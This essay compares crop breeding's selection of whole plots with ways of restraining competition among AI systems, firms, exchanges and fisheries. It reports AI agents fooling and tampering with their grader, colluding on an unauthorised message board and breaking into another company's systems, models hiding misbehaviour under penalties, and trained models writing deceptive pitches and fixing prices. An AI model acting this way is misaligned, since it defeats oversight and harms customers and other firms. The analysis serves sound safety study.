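Helping works as insurance. In normal times, a lineage with some helpers grows a little more slowly than one whose copies never help. But if people restore only the copies that helped them, the lineage without helpers disappears at the first failure, while the one with helpers survives. Helping loses this advantage when people often restore the wrong copies, or when the lineage can largely restore itself.

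If people also reward helpers in normal times, by a fraction B of what a copy normally earns, every copy helps when (2s − 1)B is at least c. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1, which depends on how accurately people choose, in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy and a cost of a tenth, the reward has to be at least 12.5% of normal earnings.

Lo and Zhao's result gives some support to designed restraint, since people outside the competition can make selection favour restraint by choosing what to restore. But nobody has measured the quantities in the model. The result also depends on the copies acting independently, because a lineage whose copies all did the same thing could not hedge in this way, and copies of one AI system may well behave alike. Even where selection favours some helping, Lo and Zhao find that it may be too little for humanity to survive.

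### The argument in five premises

The conditions that a cereal field meets suggest the following argument for designed restraint.

1. Part of the competition among AI systems or firms only redistributes gains among them and uses up resources.
2. Someone can tell that part from the rest.
3. An outsider can select against it.
4. The outsider can keep unrestrained rivals out.
5. The outsider wants what is good for those affected.

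If all five hold, an outsider can cut the wasteful competition and leave those affected better off.

### Premise 1: part of the competition only redistributes

Firms rarely compete in ways as plainly useless as a crop growing extra stem. Browser makers added tabs, video and pop-up blockers to win users from one another, and users got better browsers. Hendrycks gives this as an example of evolution outside biology, and also points out that companies have copied TikTok's addictive short clips.

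Frank's formula for plants, (x/y)(1 − y), can show the difference this makes. The term 1 − y is the group's output, which is highest when the average effort y is zero. Suppose that for firms this term is 4y(1 − y) instead. Group output is then zero with no competition, peaks at 1 when average effort is 0.5, and falls back to zero when average effort is 1. Ten unrelated firms would settle at an effort of about 0.91, with a group output of 0.33.

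An outsider who reduced the firms' effort to 0.5 would triple their output, but reducing it to 0.05 would leave them producing 0.19, less than they produced without any restraint. Weiner's 35 Chinese wheats showed a similar pattern, with yield peaking at an intermediate level of competitiveness. Breeders moved towards that peak by weighing grain, but a regulator might not know whether an industry has too much restraint or too little.

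The closest match to a long stem may be the effort to seem useful. Hendrycks lists being useful and only appearing useful as separate traits that help an AI system spread. An assistant that flatters its users may win some of them from a rival without being more useful. If every assistant flatters, none has an advantage and users get worse advice.

Many of the harms that Rönn describes fall on outsiders. A firm that pollutes a river to undercut its rivals mainly harms the people downstream, whereas growing extra stem in a wheat field harms the competing plants themselves. Firms that waste money on outdoing each other might welcome a rule that bound them all, but polluters have less reason to, so we can learn little from the crop case about how to restrain them.

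Assadi also distinguishes competition that people set up on purpose because they want its results, which can include businesses competing for customers or politicians competing for votes. Breeders do the same when they make plots compete on yield. So the premise is probably true of some competition among AI firms, but someone would have to show it for each kind of rivalry, and the case for restraint is no stronger than that evidence.

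### Premise 2: someone can tell the wasteful part from the rest

Breeders identified wasteful competition by looking at visible traits, such as height, or by measuring the grain from whole plots. Weiner's shortcut of looking for changes that would not help a single plant doesn't transfer well to AI firms. Markets have had far less time than natural selection to find changes that help an individual, so there may be changes that would help a single AI firm that nobody has thought of yet.

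The AI industry also has no obvious equivalent of grain weight. Sales measure what each firm has won, and ratings measure what users believe. Rönn describes the general problem in his Clearer Thinking interview, with the example of scientists whose careers depend on citations and publications. Once a measure is widely used, people find ways to raise it without doing better work, and their colleagues may feel forced to do the same.

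Timing also matters, because a breeder sees the result of a cereal crop within a year, while some costs of competition among AI firms might appear only when it is too late to select against anything. When Rönn wrote simple simulations of predators and prey, the predators tended to become so good at hunting that they ate all the prey and starved. Shortly before that, they would have seemed to be thriving.

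Identification is even harder when the subjects can respond strategically to being tested. Unlike wheat plants, firms can tell when they are in a trial and behave better there than elsewhere. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. Hendrycks expects capable AI systems to do something similar, and he cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on why punishment has never removed aggression from human societies. Many people with predatory tendencies hold back when they might get caught, so punishment removes only the reckless ones.

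Experts can read a program's code and still miss a trick hidden in it. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which entrants wrote code to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead, as inspectors might under a disarmament treaty. Entrants tried to make the code look honest to expert readers while letting fakes through. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material in it.

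AI systems already respond to evaluation this way. Lo and Zhao cite work in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

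Evasion does not require foresight. Farm workers who pull out every weed that stands above the rice leave the shorter ones to set seed, so the next generation is harder to spot. Lo and Zhao get a comparable result for AI systems. In their model, penalties produce genuinely good behaviour only if they are strong enough to discourage misbehaviour but not so strong that disguising it becomes the better option.

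A simple example shows how that can happen. A system that behaves well earns 90, but inspectors wrongly penalise it 10% of the time. One that misbehaves openly earns 100, but inspectors catch it 80% of the time. One that disguises its misbehaviour earns 85, because disguise takes effort, but inspectors catch it only 2% of the time.

| Penalty | Behaves well | Misbehaves openly | Misbehaves in disguise |
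|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 92 | 84.8 |
| 40 | 86 | 68 | 84.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 83 |

Open misbehaviour does best under the small penalty, and good behaviour does best under the middle one. Under the large penalty, the well-behaved system loses so much to wrongful penalties that disguise does best. More accurate inspection widens the range of penalties under which good behaviour does best. Hendrycks suggests looking inside AI systems to detect harmful plans, but adds that a system could sincerely believe a dangerous plan was safe, so even an honest report of its beliefs would not reveal the danger.

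The objection is weaker where the outsider can collect what it wants directly. A wheat line can't fake a heavy harvest, because the farmer wants the grain itself. We often want honesty or safety from AI systems, but we usually have only signs of these that a capable system could imitate.

### Premises 3 and 4: selecting, and keeping rivals out

A developer can select among its own AI systems, and a regulator can refuse to license a firm, but neither controls rivals elsewhere. Assadi's three ways to stop competitive pressure could also be used to deal with such rivals. In farming terms, one person could own every field, the neighbours could agree on what to sow, or the field could lie where no weed seed reaches it. Rönn would start with the specialised chips that developers need to train large AI systems, since very few companies design or manufacture them. His company sells technology for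 tracking where such chips are, so he has a commercial interest in this answer.

Competitors can sometimes enforce restraint themselves, without an outsider. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did this to deal with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. Every boat got its turn at the good spots, so nobody gained by racing for them. This is close to Frank's idea of fixing each competitor's share.

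Whoever imposes restraint would also have to maintain it. In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour that people establish through control erodes once they lift the restrictions, unless they keep rewarding it. Similarly, the English wheat populations became taller when breeders stopped choosing the seed.

### Premise 5: the outsider wants what is good for those affected

A breeder works for the farmer, not for the plants. This is not a problem with wheat, since nobody thinks a short plant is worse off for being short. The farmer also owns the whole harvest and so wants the whole field to do well. Breeders compete to sell seed, but that competition pushes them to breed plants that compete less, because their customers buy seed for whole fields.

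AI developers sell to a different kind of customer. A company that buys an AI agent to negotiate with other companies' agents will pay more for one that wins, just as a gardener putting a single plant in someone else's field would pay more for a tall one. Competition between developers may therefore push them to supply the competitive traits that an outsider ought to remove.

It also matters who gains from restraint. When wheat plants compete less, the farmer gets the extra grain, so breeding the plants to cooperate with each other is enough. When firms stop competing on price, their owners gain and their customers pay more, which is why many countries ban cartels. AI systems that cooperated well with each other could likewise be bad for people. Hendrycks wants AI systems to band together against any system that seeks too much power, but he warns that such a group could collude against humans.

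The people affected might not want to do the selecting. In Lo and Zhao's model, working out which AI systems have behaved well takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits. Selection then favours people who leave the work to others, so the careful choosing that kept AI systems helpful can die out. Farmers don't have this problem when they weed a field, because they keep the extra grain.

AI systems may also have interests of their own. Hendrycks advises against building ones that can suffer, and against granting AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit our ability to control which ones spread. He also thinks that less evolutionary pressure would be good for the AI systems themselves, since it would spare them constant conflict. Muir's hens are a precedent, since selecting whole cages of hens for egg production also kept more of the birds alive. But the hens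 benefited because the farmer earned more when more of them survived, and the same may not be true of AI systems and their owners.

People also disagree about what the outsider should aim for with AI systems, whereas nearly every farmer wants to raise a single number, grain per hectare. Hendrycks suggests an automated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. He worries that a small group could otherwise build its own values into powerful systems and make those values very hard to change.

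Assadi is cautious about intervening at all. He leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and notes that competition largely produced today's world, which contains many good things. He also warns that trying to stop competitive pressure could increase other risks. He describes conquest as one way a world government could arise. People who came to regret such a government might be unable to remove it, whereas a farmer who regrets a variety can sow another the next year.

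## Selecting AI systems by group results

A developer that trains its own AI models is closer to a wheat breeder's position than anyone else in the industry, because it decides which versions to copy and which to delete. Boudry and Friederich use this kind of control as the test of domestication in *The Selfish Machine*. They count an animal as domesticated if people decide which individuals reproduce, so most house cats fail the test because they choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich judge that AI systems pass, since people decide which models to develop and release.

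The developer meets some of the other conditions for restraint more easily than a farmer does. Copies of a trained model are identical, so producing a uniform group takes only computing time, whereas Vain and colleagues spent two years multiplying seed for their first plots. The developer can also keep rivals' systems out of the training. But the group's output is much harder to measure than the weight of grain, and the developer competes with other developers, which affects what it wants from its models.

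Controlling what gets copied does not make the result safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for how lethal they are.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this a "breeder" scenario. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* names wheat and rice among the products of breeder selection, but crops may be a misleading comparison. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, plant and animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control reproduction. Higher grain yield, for example, does not make wheat better at escaping from the farm. Developers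 select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make them better at deceiving people. If control is less than perfect, selection then favours the systems that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls developers' cycles of variation and selection "domesticated evolution", because people set the benchmarks and control the copying at each stage. He and Friederich argue that selfishness could build up by natural selection only if each generation became slightly more selfish and the designers never selected against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,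 add that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone can measure it. Both sides want people to keep control of copying. If they do, the kind of system a developer gets depends on what it selects for.

### Rewarding the winner or the group

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI systems, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. After an agent acts, it receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that raised the reward more likely. The developer can reward each agent for how well it does against the others, or use shared reward, which gives every agent the same number based on what the group achieved together. The developer has the same choice when copying agents. It can copy the agents that earned the most individually, or every member of the group that earned the most together, as Muir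 did with his cages of hens.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats these rules as two points on a single scale. Suppose an agent's reward is its own result plus *a* times the average result of the others. At *a* = −1, the rewards always add up to zero, so an agent's reward can rise only if another's falls. At *a* = 0, an agent's reward depends only on its own result. In a group of ten, *a* = 9 makes every agent's reward equal to the group's total result.

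The tall plant in Griffing's example gained 9 seeds, while each of its nine neighbours lost 2. An agent that behaved like this would change its reward by 9 − 2*a*, where *a* is the weight on the others' average result relative to its own. Its reward would still rise at *a* = 1, when the two count equally, and would fall only when *a* is above 4.5. A developer who adds a little concern for others to a competitive reward may therefore not change the agent's behaviour.

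*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), an early experiment, used both rules at once. One part of each agent chose its actions, and the researchers selected that part by the agent's own reward. A second part, shared by all the agents in a group, set what counted as a reward during training, and the researchers selected it by the group's total. Each agent therefore still acted for itself, but competition between groups had shaped what it was trying to get.

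### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models to compete for an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty different people choosing between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of these people preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

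The researchers then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new items, and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for misleading or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
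| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. With either training method, the problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

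Some of the changes are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in a thousand to 26, an increase that another round of training might not reproduce. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from 17 in a thousand to 48, is harder to dismiss. The simulated audience seems to have been a fair guide to real buyers, because people who compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

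El and Zou did not train a group of models for its joint result, so we can't tell from their experiment whether shared reward would have prevented the harm. That probably depends on where the extra sales come from. If two sellers are dividing a fixed number of customers, a misleading pitch takes sales from the other seller, as a long stem takes light from neighbouring plants, and a reward for their combined sales removes the reason to use it. If misleading pitches bring in new customers, shared reward favours them, because the buyers they harm are outside the group.

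Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, describe a similar result by Ying and colleagues. Agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each round began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

### When agents copy the best earners

In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language-model agents could give up resources to benefit one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the design can't separate the effect of selection from a drift in how newcomers wrote their strategies. Vain and colleagues' study of oats and barley had the same weakness, because they didn't grow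 an unselected line for comparison.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four recent language models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for playing the game a thousand times in a row. Twelve players then competed, and players with higher scores were more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, until only one attitude was left.

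Each model wrote its strategies under three prompt styles, giving twelve combinations with 500 runs each. The last column shows the lowest and highest results among the twelve.

| Starting population | Moves that went wrong | Aggressive share at the start | Runs in which aggression took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each attitude | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| Four of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
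| Eight aggressive, two of each other | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

If attitude made no difference, aggression would take over in about the same share of runs as its share of the starting population. Without errors, it always took over less often than that. In the best case for cooperation, four cooperative and neutral players held out against eight aggressive ones in 88% of runs. With errors and an aggressive majority, aggression took over about as often as expected by chance.

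The cooperative strategies did well because they retaliated. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round when playing each other. Against aggressive opponents they cooperated on fewer than 3% of moves, so the aggressive players got only about 1.1 points a round. A short wheat plant can't retaliate, since it stays short whatever grows beside it. Errors probably hurt the cooperative players because a mistaken defection looks like aggression and provokes retaliation.

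Aggressive strategies also improved when the models could criticise and rewrite them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones before rewriting and 91% as much afterwards. Their share of wins in evenly mixed populations without errors rose from 2% to 23%.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, includes a test in which better-performing models spread. The test started with equal numbers of each model, and GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, which occasionally defected, lost share to the others.

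### Larger groups

Cooperation did much worse when more agents took part in each game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a collective or a selfish instruction. The assistants were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. After playing, users compared earnings and tended to copy the model and instruction of whoever had earned more. In the table, 100% is the highest total the players could have earned and 0% the lowest.

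| Game | Joint earnings, groups of 4 | Joint earnings, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Paying to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users choose the collective instruction, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such users. Those groups earn the most, and other users copy them. A group of 64 consisting entirely of such users would practically never form by chance. Similarly, in Frank's plant formula, unrelated plants in groups of four produce a quarter of their possible output, while those in groups of 64 produce under 2%.

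Players in larger groups also get back less of what they contribute. The game doubles each contribution to the shared fund and divides it equally among the group, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The simulation can't show how much of the collapse comes from this lower return and how much from the lack of uniform groups.

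Cooperative populations therefore withstand uncooperative entrants when each player can recognise an offender and retaliate. In a large anonymous group, a player who stops cooperating in retaliation punishes everyone. Too much cooperation can also invite exploitation. In the disaster game, only half of the group has to contribute, but more than half did in collective groups, so a selfish entrant could contribute nothing without causing the disaster.

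These are simple games with two moves, and Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk rather than a prediction. The 2026 experiments also selected each agent by its own earnings, whereas a developer could fill each test group with copies of one version and keep the version whose group did best. But a model that did well in that test would still meet other models after release, and its users could tell it to be selfish. The developer would then have no more control over the mix of models than a breeder has over seed that farmers save and resow.

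### Cooperation at other people's expense

The main difficulty with selecting for joint results is that a group can do well by taking from people outside it. Under Hamilton's rule, harm to unrelated outsiders doesn't count against a trait that helps close relatives. Copies of one AI model are as closely related as a group can be, so the rule predicts restraint among them but gives no reason to expect it towards anyone else.

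Selecting AI agents by their group's results can reward price fixing. Pilgrim and colleagues describe work by Tian in which one AI system wrote strategic advice for two agents selling in the same market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. This cooperation benefits the sellers, so a developer who selected agents by their combined profit would keep them, even though customers would pay more.

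Agents may also coordinate when nobody has planned it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to this summary, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that tried to fool their grading system were supposed to work separately but exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Selection for joint results would tend to strengthen this ability, because groups that coordinate well score better.

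Selecting AI systems by group results could favor groups that gain at the expense of outsiders. Farmers don't have this problem because they take the whole harvest. To avoid it, an AI developer would have to include effects on customers and bystanders in each group's result, or test how each group treats outsiders as well as what it produces.

### What counts as the harvest

A developer who selects groups needs a measure of what they produce, and selecting on a poor measure can make the groups worse. Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. All the agents were built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another ignored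 mistakes and charged agents for each token (a short chunk of text) they wrote. In a third condition, agents earned nothing and the researchers replaced two at random each round. The last column divides average tokens by the share of correct answers, so its figures are approximate.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
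| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 840 → 470 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 840 → 1,600 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 820 → 570 |

The market that charged for tokens produced agents that wrote half as much but were nearly always wrong, so each correct answer used about twice as many tokens as before. Nobody had told the agents about the prices, and they got no feedback, so they could not have been cheating on purpose. Their instructions drifted towards lines such as "You are a silent calculator" because agents with instructions like that lost money more slowly.

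Judging each population as a whole would not have helped if the developer had used the same prices. An agent earned 100 units per answer and paid one unit per token. At those prices, the average loss fell from 209 units per answer to 60, so the developer would have concluded that the population had improved.

Accuracy fell because it was linked to token use. Across 1,751 agents, the two had a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Crop breeders had a similar problem when the genes that shortened wheat stems also shortened the coleoptile. Breeders could see which seedlings failed to emerge, but a developer may not know which traits of a model are linked. Hendrycks doubts that a better training objective can easily remove some harmful traits, such as a system becoming harder to understand or making people more dependent on it.

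A group can also raise its score without doing better work. Suppose five agents each do ten tasks, get eight right, and check one another's answers. If they check honestly, the group scores 40 out of 50. If every checker passes everything, it scores 50, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring group keeps the one with no real checking. An agent that competed with the others would at least have a reason to report their mistakes. A developer who selects whole groups would need to check the work independently.

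### When every copy fails in the same way

Uniform copies cooperate more easily, but they also share the same faults, just as all the plants in a field of one wheat variety share a weakness to rust. In the shared-resource game, groups of Gemini strategies did well with four players, whatever their instructions. With 64 players, groups of only Gemini's collective strategies earned half of what was possible, while collective groups from Claude and GPT still did well. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups would have missed this problem, and it would have affected every user who relied on the model at the same time.

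Selection can also produce this uniformity without anyone intending it. In eight of the ten runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. That never happened when the researchers replaced agents at random. If that founder's instructions had a flaw, nearly all the agents would have inherited it.

Some variety among AI systems may be worth keeping. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) found that populations whose members differed in how much they cared about others' rewards could perform well as a group. A developer could keep several versions of a model and select each for how well its copies work together. But once those versions interact, they form a mixture in which the more selfish ones may gain at the others' expense.

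## Regulators in the breeder's position

Regulators tend to change the rules of a contest so that firms no longer gain from trying to outdo a rival. They rarely choose which firms survive, as a breeder chooses seed. The best-measured example of such a rule change comes from stock exchanges, where traders race to react to news and the exchange's computers record who won.

### The race to trade first

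Market makers are firms that post a price at which they will sell a share and a slightly lower one at which they will buy it. The gap, or spread, is their income and a cost to the investors who trade with them. If a market maker offers shares at £10.01 and public news then makes them worth £10.05, anyone who buys before it cancels the offer gains 4 pence a share. The market maker hurries to cancel, other fast firms hurry to buy, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time in order of arrival.

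High-frequency trading firms all see the same news, so only speed decides which of them win. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists what firms buy to become faster, including microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. If all the firms become faster by the same amount, none gains on the others, just as no wheat plant catches more light when the whole field grows taller.

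Equal speed does not end the race either, because the exchange still has to process one message first. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives the example of ten equally fast firms reacting to the same news. One is the market maker trying to cancel its quote and the other nine are trying to buy, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten. Market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, which raises trading costs for ordinary investors.

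*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. The market maker would nearly always have time to cancel. If it didn't, firms wanting its shares would have to outbid one another in the same auction, pushing the price towards £10.05 and leaving little to win. On the London Stock Exchange, the winner of a race typically beats the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. If news arrived at a random moment, that lead would matter about one time in 10,000 at most.

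Budish and colleagues also estimated that the race to exploit price differences between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index was worth about $75 million a year. Extending such estimates to the whole market was hard because ordinary trading data include only successful orders, so researchers couldn't see who had tried to buy a stale offer and failed.

Aquilina and colleagues solved this with the exchange's message records, which include the failures. Aquilina and O'Neill worked for Britain's financial regulator, which can legally demand such records, and the London Stock Exchange handed over nine weeks of them from 2015. There were 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the shares of an average company among Britain's hundred largest, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. The prize in an average race was only about £2. Six firms accounted for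 more than 80% of both the wins and the losses.

For everyone else, the races added about 50 pence to the cost of trading £10,000 of shares. The total cost was about £3, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut it by 17%. Across the world's share markets, firms could win about $5 billion a year from such races. That limits what they would sensibly spend on speed but does not show what they do spend. The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in one country, and Budish co-wrote both the study and the original proposal.

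### Slowing the exchange down

Several exchanges have tried a milder remedy, a short delay between receiving an order and acting on it. An equal delay for everyone would not change who came first, but delaying only the firms trying to take a posted price gives the market maker time to withdraw it. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, describe an experiment by Khapko and Zoican in which one-sided delays cut spending on fast technology by 20% and equal delays did not change it.

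The table sets out five cases, mostly from their review. A resting order is one that waits in the exchange's list for someone to accept it.

| Exchange | Change | Orders it affected | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSX Alpha, Canada, 2015 | Random delay of 1–3 milliseconds | All except resting orders above a minimum size | One study found wider spreads, another found slightly lower trading costs |
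| Aquis, Europe, 2016 | Outright ban | Orders with which firms trading on their own account take a posted price | Spreads 11% narrower, twice as many shares on offer at the best price |
| IEX, United States, 2016 | Delay of 350 microseconds | All except automatic price updates to certain resting orders | Narrower spreads across the American market |
| NYSE American, 2017 | Delay of 350 microseconds | Orders and the exchange's data feed | Little difference |
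| Eurex, Germany, 2019 | Delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds | Orders that take a posted price | Narrower spreads |

The finding about NYSE American comes from a finance dissertation by Zhu (2022), which also confirms the improvement at IEX. The two Canadian studies are hard to reconcile because TSX Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay. There is also some evidence from outside finance. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* reports that on the betting exchange Betfair, where a delay had existed for more than a decade, spreads narrowed and betting increased whenever the delay grew longer.

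Eurex's case can be examined more closely because it shared its market almost equally with a rival, Euronext. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, studied options on French shares, contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Among options that both exchanges offered, Eurex's spreads fell by 8.5% after the delay began, and the quantity on offer at the best price rose by 17.3%. On Euronext, which had changed nothing, spreads fell by 7.2% and the quantity rose by 23.7%. A rough indicator of fast traders' presence fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, so some probably moved to Euronext.

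An earlier model by Brolley and Cimon predicted that the undelayed exchange would get worse as fast traders gathered there. Le Moign suggests that spreads on Euronext narrowed instead because the newcomers competed with its existing traders. Something else may have improved both exchanges that year. Euronext would normally be the comparison that rules this out, but it is a poor one if Eurex's traders had moved there.

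### Taiwan's auctions

Taiwan provided the largest test of batching, by moving away from it. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched all its orders in auctions until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Between 2010 and 2014 it had shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that this made the market work better.

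Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea. After the switch, market makers lost more to traders who took their stale prices, as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. Trading costs rose mainly in heavily traded shares, while in the least traded ones the two effects cancelled out. Trading volume also rose.

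Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using Hong Kong as its comparison, the firm calculated that continuous trading saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. Citadel Securities is a leading high-frequency trader with an interest in the answer, and some steps in its analysis are loose. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, which the firm treats as a 15% gain, although the relative gain is about 8% (1.95/1.80). It also had no spread to measure in the auctions, so it used the size of two-minute price movements instead.

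The comparison by Indriawan and colleagues deserves more weight because they calculated trading costs from the unfilled orders left after each auction and tried several time periods. But the switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, and both comparisons assume that Taiwan's market would otherwise have moved like another country's. The five-second interval between auctions was also fifty times as long as the one Budish and colleagues had in mind, so the result is weak evidence about much shorter auctions.

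### Who profits from the race

Exchanges do not take part in the speed race, yet few have tried to end it. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, explain that exchanges compete hard on trading fees but make good profits from selling speed, for example through faster data feeds or space for a trader's computers beside their own. Ending the race would destroy that income. The race also adds to trading volume, on which exchanges earn fees, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde think exchanges fear losing the fast traders to a rival that does not delay orders.

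Breeders sell seed to people who want a productive field, but an exchange's most valuable customers include the traders who race each other on speed. Being outside the contest is therefore not enough to make someone a good selector. In November 2019, two years after introducing the delay on NYSE American, NYSE announced that it planned to remove it (NYSE, 2019).

Where batching has returned, it runs beside continuous trading. Markets Media's *Cboe’s Periodic Auctions for US Equities Trading Approved* describes auctions that last a tenth of a second and run on one of the American operator Cboe's exchanges without interrupting ordinary trading. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) counts more than 1,562 different shares in them in September 2025. But a firm that profits from speed can ignore them. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* notes that such auctions have not caught on and calls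 for designed market experiments to find out why.

In these American cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a design that one exchange had proposed rather than imposing one on the whole market, and even its approval led to a legal fight. In 2025 it allowed IEX to open an options exchange with a 350-microsecond delay. According to Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch* (2025), Citadel Securities said the design took money from millions of investors to benefit IEX and a few market makers, while the SEC reasoned that investors do not usually trade in microseconds.

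Citadel Securities then asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval, and the court refused in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, 2026). The firm had argued that IEX was addressing a problem that did not exist, but the judges found substantial evidence that the races harm the options market. An appeals court had earlier upheld the use of IEX's technology for shares (Markets Media, *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options*).

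### Shares of the catch

Fisheries regulators have gone further and imposed restraint on whole industries. Many used to set a total catch for the season and close the fishery once the boats had landed it. This gave each crew a reason to fish faster than the others, with bigger engines and in worse weather, and seasons shrank. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats were landing the whole year's catch in a few 24-hour openings.

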